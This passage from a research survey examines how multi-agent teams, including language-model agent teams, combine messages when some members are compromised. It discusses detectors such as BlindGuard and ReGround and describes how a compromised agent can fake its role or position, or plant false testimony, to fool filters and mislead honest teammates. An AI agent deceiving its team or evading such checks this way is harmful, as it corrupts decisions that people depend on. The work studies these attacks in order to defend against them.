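CroMAC did better than AME under attack on all four tasks, though the results varied widely between training runs. The comparison favours CroMAC because the attacker altered every message, and AME is designed for cases where most messages are intact. The gap sometimes closed with stronger perturbations, and on the StarCraft task AME was ahead by 43 to 34 at the highest strength.

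The foraging task is the most relevant to lone reports, because Yuan and colleagues changed it so that only one agent can see the map. Without an attack, AME did no worse than CroMAC there, but this is weak evidence against the claim that voting discards lone reports. With three agents, each receiver gets only two messages, so uninformed teammates can't outvote the one that can see the map. A team of nine would be a better test.

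CroMAC therefore protects against a noisy or slightly distorted radio link. Its guarantee does not cover a compromised teammate that can send arbitrary messages, however well the method combines different views.

### Ranking agents by what they do

A receiver may also learn from how a teammate behaves over time. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) applies this idea to traffic lights that learn to coordinate by exchanging messages with nearby junctions. After a simulated run, the method profiles each light by which actions it takes in which situations, how varied those actions are, how much traffic it observes, how well it does, and how strongly it connects to its neighbours in the learned communication network. The Isolation Forest algorithm then ranks the lights by how easily random splits of the data separate each one from the rest.

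This check looks for lights that are unlike the others, whereas the checks above compare each light's behavior with what a light in its place should do. It therefore relies on a new form of the median's assumption that honest teammates send similar messages.

The results depended on the attack and the size of the network. Murimi measured the chance that the detector ranks a compromised light above an honest one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With 100 lights, a tenth of them compromised, a version that combined behaviour with communication reached 0.98 when the compromised lights always showed the same phase. The same version averaged 0.57 when attackers inverted the lights' observations. With 25 lights, its average over all attacks was 0.58. Another version scored 0.39 on inverted observations with 100 lights, which is worse than guessing.

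Murimi did not measure how often the detector flags honest lights with unusual traffic, but the results show that it does flag some honest lights. The detector received the true share of compromised lights and flagged exactly that many, so it flagged one honest light for every attacker it missed. In the best cases with 100 lights, between two and three of the ten flagged were honest. With 25 lights, about half of those flagged were honest, even in the two conditions that Murimi highlights for that grid.

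There are good reasons to expect that some of them were simply in unusual places:

- The profile includes the average and the variability of a light's observations, as well as its reward. A junction beside a stadium would stand out on match day.
- One measure adds up a light's communication with all its neighbours. If two lights treat each neighbour the same way, one with four neighbours scores twice as high as one with two, and in one version of the detector a higher score means less trust.
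- The detector always flags a fixed number. If operators expected a tenth of 100 lights to be compromised when none was, it would flag ten honest ones.

Murimi recognises that congestion elsewhere may cause a low reward, and leaves the choice of a threshold for real use to future work. A viewpoint-aware version could compare each traffic light with others that have similar traffic and the same number of neighbours, or with its own record on similar days. Either comparison would need more data than a single run provides.

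False alarms matter because the obvious response is to disconnect the flagged traffic lights from the network. Murimi tried this and found that it did not help reliably. In one test with random noise, it made traffic significantly worse.

### Teammates with different roles

Roles are harder to handle than positions, and few published rules seem to condition robust aggregation explicitly on the sender's role. The nearest work treats senders as interchangeable. The voting scheme of Sun and colleagues works for any receiver that gets more honest messages than compromised ones, whatever each sender could know. In Yu and colleagues' tests, all agents share one policy and one reliability classifier.

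A simple calculation illustrates what role-aware aggregation could add. Four ordinary cameras and one thermal camera point at a smoke-filled corridor, where the probability of a fire is 0.05. The thermal camera detects 95% of fires, while each ordinary camera detects only 10% because it cannot see through smoke. Every camera gives a false alarm 2% of the time, independently of the others. The thermal camera reports a fire, and the four ordinary cameras report a clear corridor.

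If all five teammates are honest, the probability of a fire is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.95 \times 0.9^4}{0.05 \times 0.95 \times 0.9^4 + 0.95 \times 0.02 \times 0.98^4} \approx 0.64$$

The four clear reports are little evidence against a fire, because ordinary cameras would usually send them during a fire too. A receiver that treated all five cameras as thermal cameras would put the probability of a fire at about 0.002%, and the median report would be that the corridor is clear.

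To use this, the receiver needs detection rates for each role under each condition, including smoke. Someone has to measure them, or the team has to learn them from runs in which the truth later becomes known. A learned filter like that of Mitchell and colleagues would need a separate model of how messages should correlate for each pair of roles. Four roles would require ten models, counting pairs that share a role. Rare roles would be the hardest to model, although they are the most likely to hold unique information.

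### Proving a role or a position

All these checks can make matters worse if the sender chooses its own role or position. In the camera example, suppose a compromised ordinary camera claims to be a second thermal camera and reports a clear corridor. The receiver's estimated probability of a fire drops from 64% to 9%, so with the earlier penalties of 10 for a collision and 1 for a detour, it should now go in. The same false report would have made almost no difference if the camera had sent it under its true role.

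An attacker can similarly lie about its position. If its message clashes with those of its neighbours, it can claim to be far away, where the filter of Mitchell and colleagues expects no correlation. In the earlier table, this raises the filter's confidence in the attacker from 0.3% to 90%. The attacker can also report a false fire and claim to be alone past the bend, where no teammate can contradict it. An attacker hiding a real fire can claim that something blocked its view. In MATE, each sender estimates its own field of view, so a compromised sender could understate that field until its silence no longer counted against it. Hallyburton and Pajic list false positions among the possible threats, but they study attacks on the detected objects.

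Cryptographic signatures show which device sent a message, which stops one captured radio from posing as several witnesses. Roles seldom change during a mission, so the team can also record in advance which key belongs to the thermal camera, and the receiver can then ignore any claim in a message about its sender's equipment. But a signature does not show that the sender is honest. Hallyburton and Pajic assume an insider that has valid keys, as a captured teammate would.

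A position changes constantly, so the receiver has to check it by physical means. Mitchell and colleagues mention earlier work that compares a sender's reported location with the strength of its radio signal in different directions, and suggest that such methods could complement theirs. The receiver may also see some teammates directly, or notice that a teammate's reported positions imply it crossed the building in a second. Indoors, walls and reflections would make radio measurements less precise, and a check that can't tell one side of a bend from the other would help little in the corridor.

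Verifying a lone witness's position does not show that the witness is telling the truth, but it makes an attack harder, because only a teammate that is really past the bend can be the lone witness there. If one of nine teammates is past the bend, an attacker who captures a radio at random has a one-in-nine chance of getting that teammate's. If the receiver accepts claimed positions without verifying them, any of the nine radios would work.

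## Does the same problem arise among language-model agents with different evidence?

Language-model agents send one another text, so a receiver cannot sort their messages or average them entry by entry. The team still has to turn several messages into one decision, and some common methods penalise a message for differing from the others, as a median does.

### How teams combine text

| Method | How it reaches a decision | A lone message that differs from the rest |
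|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Counts the agents' final answers | Loses |
| Debate | Agents read one another's messages, revise their answers, then usually vote | Can change other agents' answers before the vote |
| Summariser or manager | One agent reads every message and writes the answer | Survives if that agent considers it important |
| Median of scores | Takes the middle of the agents' numerical ratings | Loses |
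| Geometric median of embeddings | Returns the message closest to the centre of all messages | Loses |
| Anomaly detector | Cuts off the agents whose messages look least like the others | Loses, and so do the sender's later messages |

When an odd number of agents choose between two options, coded 0 and 1, the majority answer is the median. Majority voting therefore assumes that most honest agents can find the right answer from what they know, which is reasonable when five copies of a model solve the same maths problem.

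An embedding is a vector that encodes a text's meaning, so texts with similar content have nearby vectors. The geometric median of several embeddings is a point, not a text, so the receiver has to return the message whose embedding is nearest to it. If four agents write that they have nothing to report and one describes a fire, the receiver returns one of the four empty reports.

Debates and summarisers do not score messages by similarity, so they don't have to assume that honest agents send similar messages. Whether a report from only one agent is kept depends on how the models judge it. They may still dilute it, as the teams in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* did with their experts' views.

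### Removing the agent that sounds different

Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, describe a detector that comes very close to the median's premise. It turns each agent's message into an embedding, and a small neural network combines this with the embeddings of the agent's neighbours and the average over the whole team. The result is a vector $z_i$ for each agent. The agent's anomaly score is its average similarity to the N agents in the team, with the sign reversed:

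$$s_i = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)$$

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The system then cuts the communication links of the K agents with the highest scores.

Suppose four teammates report nothing unusual and the fifth reports a fire. If the four have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.3 to the fifth, BlindGuard gives each of them a score of −0.80 and the fifth a score of −0.44. With K = 1, it cuts off the fifth. When the vectors are scaled to the same length, ranking agents by this score is the same as ranking them by their total squared distance to all the others. BlindGuard's score is therefore Krum's score without the restriction to near neighbours.

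Miao and colleagues train their network only on conversations without an attack. They add random noise to the embeddings of some agents and train the network to place the unaltered agents close together and the noisy ones far away. This reinforces the premise by teaching the network that normal agents resemble one another.

BlindGuard was tested mainly on teams of GPT-4o-mini agents with three compromised members, and K, the number of agents it flags, was also set to three. On commonsense questions, an attack that altered agents' prompts succeeded 33% to 50% of the time without a defence and 22% to 30% of the time with BlindGuard, depending on how the agents were connected. Across all the attacks, BlindGuard's detection score (AUC, where 50% is no better than guessing) ranged from 60% to 94%. Because it flagged as many agents as there were attackers, it flagged one honest agent for every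 attacker it missed, as with Murimi's traffic lights.

Miao and colleagues examined some of these mistakes. In one case, the agents had to estimate the chance that a pupil would have to hand in his homework. BlindGuard could treat honest agents as outliers if they gave only a short calculation, used an unusual format or added an assumption of their own. It also missed malicious agents whose messages stayed on topic and sounded like the rest. Miao and colleagues conclude that BlindGuard may not handle stealthy attacks or honest differences in reasoning style well.

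All the agents in that case had the same question and the same facts. Messages from agents with different evidence would differ in content as well as style, so false alarms should be more common, though the experiments do not measure this.

The test without attackers also leaves this question open. Accuracy on commonsense questions was the same with and without BlindGuard in seven of eight comparisons, and fell from 90.0% to 88.3% with it in the other. The detector normally cuts off a fixed number of agents, so it probably removed three honest ones each time. Removing them does little harm when every agent has the same information, because the remaining agents can still answer, but a search team would lose any information that only the removed members had seen.

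### When nobody votes for the right answer

A vote can also fail when no agent starts with the right answer. Suppose five robots have to choose between an east exit and a west exit. They all know the same two advantages of the east exit, and each knows about a different hazard on the way there. If they count the reasons equally, each robot has two reasons for going east and one against, so all five vote east. Together, they know five reasons against the east exit and only two in favour. No rule that combines the five votes can choose west.

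*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), by Li, Naito and Shirado, adapts the hidden profile, a task from social psychology, to language models. All agents receive the same facts favouring a wrong option, and each also receives private facts. The private facts support the right option once the agents combine them. A control condition gives a single agent all the facts. The difference between its accuracy and the team's measures how much the team loses through interaction rather than poor reasoning.

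The resulting benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks. According to *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), its main finding is that agents can combine disclosed facts but struggle to notice that others lack information and to bring out facts that nobody has mentioned. An aggregation rule cannot correct this, because the missing fact never reaches it. *Consilience* (2026) argues that such teams need a controller that decides when to ask for missing evidence, when to challenge a conclusion and when to stop the discussion.

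### Voting compared with other methods

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested voting most directly, in *Right Answers, Wrong States*. They divided medical cases among agents by type of information, so that one agent might have the laboratory results and another the patient's medication. They also divided descriptions of disasters among agents representing bodies such as hospitals and transport authorities. Each private fact went to only one agent. One agent also received false evidence for a wrong answer, and a description shared with all the agents contained more false facts supporting that answer.

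The table gives the percentage of questions that teams answered correctly. GPT-4o could find the answer from the original shared facts alone in the first type of medical case, but not in the second.

| Method | GPT-4o: shared facts enough | GPT-4o: private facts needed | GPT-4o: disasters | Gemini 3.5 Flash: shared facts enough | Gemini 3.5 Flash: private facts needed | Gemini 3.5 Flash: disasters |
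|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 23.2 | 8.0 | 59.1 | 32.4 | 17.2 | 52.7 |
| Speaking in turn | 60.3 | 57.8 | 74.2 | 80.1 | 83.1 | 60.2 |
| Manager | 65.8 | 56.2 | 60.2 | 87.1 | 86.5 | 59.1 |
| Weighting by confidence | 52.6 | 34.1 | 69.9 | 85.8 | 84.3 | 59.1 |
| ReGround | 76.6 | 66.1 | 80.6 | 90.0 | 87.1 | 64.5 |

Voting did by far the worst on the medical cases, especially when the answer required private facts. Its scores of 8.0% and 17.2% were lower than random guessing among four or five options would give. On the disaster cases the gap was much smaller, and with only 93 cases, a difference of a few points may be noise.

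Different evidence is probably not the only reason for the poor results. Every agent read the same false shared facts, so the voters tended to make the same mistake. A median does not protect against a false document that misleads most of the honest senders. The methods also differ in how much the agents read of one another's messages, so the gap between voting and a manager reflects both the final rule and the sharing of evidence. The test doesn't show how often voting would discard one honest agent's decisive fact if the shared description were correct.

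Wan and colleagues tested GPT-4o agents that each held part of the information, all of it true, and collaborated in the standard way rather than only voting. They measured how well the team's reconstruction of the case preserved the facts and whether its answer was right. In the medical cases of the first type, the reconstruction scored 58.0%, against 88.2% for a complete and reliable description, while answer accuracy fell only from 94.3% to 87.8%. No agent lied and no robust rule filtered messages, so the team lost much of the evidence through how it shared and recorded facts.

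A team can therefore answer correctly even though it has lost a fact, just as its average success rate can stay high when it loses a lone witness. It can also answer correctly with false facts in its record. Wan and colleagues took 100 medical cases that teams had answered correctly despite false facts in their reconstructions, and asked for a broader treatment plan based on each reconstruction. In 43 cases, the plan was inconsistent with one based on the true facts.

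### Finding the misleading agent

The teams were also poor at finding the agent with the false evidence. Across seven models and three sets of cases, teams using standard collaboration identified it 14.3% of the time. Guessing would have been right about 15% of the time, since the teams had about seven or eight agents on medical cases and five or six on disaster cases.

The evidence did allow better results. Wan and colleagues' own method, ReGround, looks for two agents whose claims conflict and asks the remaining agents for evidence on either side. The agent with less support becomes a suspect. After several rounds, the method checks each suspect against the evidence of agents who are not suspects, removes unsupported claims from the shared description, and answers from the rest. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found the misleading agent in 68% of one type of medical case, 63% of the other, and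 90% of the disasters.

ReGround checks whether other evidence supports a claim, not whether other messages resemble it. This can work even though no two agents hold the same private fact, because the researchers wrote the false evidence to conflict with the complete case. The other agents' facts can therefore refute it. ReGround would probably still flag the wrong agent if an honest agent's fact had no support and a liar's claim happened to fit what the others knew.

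### One of two witnesses lies

Yan and colleagues look more closely at what a team does with exclusive evidence. In each of their 120 stories, an object moves from place to place, and five agents have to work out where it ended up. Each agent sees only some of the moves, and exactly two see the last one.

In one story, a turnip starts in a green pantry, moves to a blue box, then to a green bottle, and then back to the pantry. Of the five agents, two last saw it in the blue box, one in the bottle, and two in the pantry, having witnessed the last move. A vote on these sightings is a tie between the blue box and the pantry, although every report is honest. If one witness to the last move falsely reports the bottle, the correct answer gets only one vote and comes last. The agents can solve the puzzle only by using the sightings to put the moves in order.

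Teams of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5 agents often managed this. Each agent gave a private answer, saw the others' testimony, and then had three rounds of discussion. At the start, no team had a majority for the right place. The next table shows the final outcomes of 360 runs, counting only the votes of the four agents other than the potential liar, three of whom had to agree for a majority.

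| Outcome | Everyone honest | One of the two witnesses lies |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the right place | 72.5% | 14.2% |
| Majority for the place the liar named | 4.4% | 43.3% |
| No consensus | 22.5% | 42.2% |
| Majority for another place | 0.6% | 0.3% |

A further test with GPT-5.5 more closely resembles the case of the lone witness in the corridor. One of the two witnesses gave no relevant evidence and left before the discussion, so only one agent could report the last move. The other four still reached a majority for the right place in 93 of 120 runs. Discussion can therefore preserve a report that a vote on sightings would discard, at least when the rest of the team's evidence fits it. When the departing witness left a false account instead of none, correct majorities dropped to 37.

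The fall from 72.5% to 14.2% overstates how badly the teams reasoned. The agents knew that at most one of them might be unreliable. Once a witness had lied, the evidence fitted either witness being the liar. Telling which one had lied would have taken three witnesses (2f + 1, where f = 1 is the largest number of unreliable agents). "Unknown" was therefore the best answer, so some of the runs without a consensus were sensible. The 43.3% of runs that settled on the liar's answer were clear mistakes.

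The final vote caused only a small part of these mistakes. Most arose earlier, when honest agents accepted the false testimony. Individual votes were right 75.0% of the time when every agent was honest, but only 24.4% of the time when there was a liar. Picking one agent's answer at random would therefore have been right 24.4% of the time, compared with 14.2% for the majority rule.

The three agents who had not seen the last move referred to both witnesses about equally often, so they did not simply overlook the honest one. They endorsed the liar's account in 70.7% of their statements and the honest witness's in 25.4%. One reason may be that in every story, one or two honest agents had last seen the object where the liar said it was. Their true but outdated reports made the lie look well supported.

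Repetition made the problem worse. By the third round, statements based only on the false testimony were on average 2.7 steps removed from it, compared with 1.3 steps for statements based only on the true testimony. An agent that counts messages instead of witnesses mistakes each repetition for new support. Yan and colleagues recommend that teams keep first-hand evidence separate from repeated claims and check where each claim came from.

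When three observers who had seen none of the moves joined the discussion, the number of majorities for the liar's answer fell by 90%, but there were also fewer majorities for the right answer. The observers mainly made the teams less certain. That is an improvement here, because the evidence did not justify a firm answer, but it would not help a team that had to choose a corridor at once.

### Too much agreement in a search team

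Agents can also come to agree just by exchanging messages, without a liar or a median. *The Cost of Consensus* (Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2026) shows this with four simulated agents that search a 50 × 50 grid for a hidden target. The agents are not language models. Each keeps a probability for every cell, updates it from what it sees nearby and moves towards the most probable cell. A single agent can cover at most 40% of the grid in the time available, so the agents need to search different places.

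Farr and colleagues compared four ways of communicating. The table shows how often at least two agents reached the target and how often the agents had nearly identical beliefs when the search failed. Each row is based on 1,000 searches with a perfect network.

| What agents send | Messages per search | Success | Failed searches in which agents agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40.4% | |
| Their best guess, at every step | 1,856 | 38.8% | 96.3% |
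| Their five most probable cells, at every step | 1,537 | 63.9% | 99.0% |
| The same five cells, but only after a marked change in their uncertainty | 19 | 73.4% | 6.2% |

When the agents messaged constantly, they counted the same evidence repeatedly. Once one agent became confident about a wrong cell, its messages raised the others' confidence, and their replies then seemed to confirm its belief. Sending messages only when an agent had learned something new interrupted this loop and let the agents keep searching in different places.

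The rule for combining beliefs is almost the opposite of a median because it gives more weight to senders that are more certain. The one agent that finds the target therefore has a strong influence on the rest, but a false report of certainty would have the same influence. Farr and colleagues cap the weight of any single sender at 0.8 but did not test the rule against an attacker.
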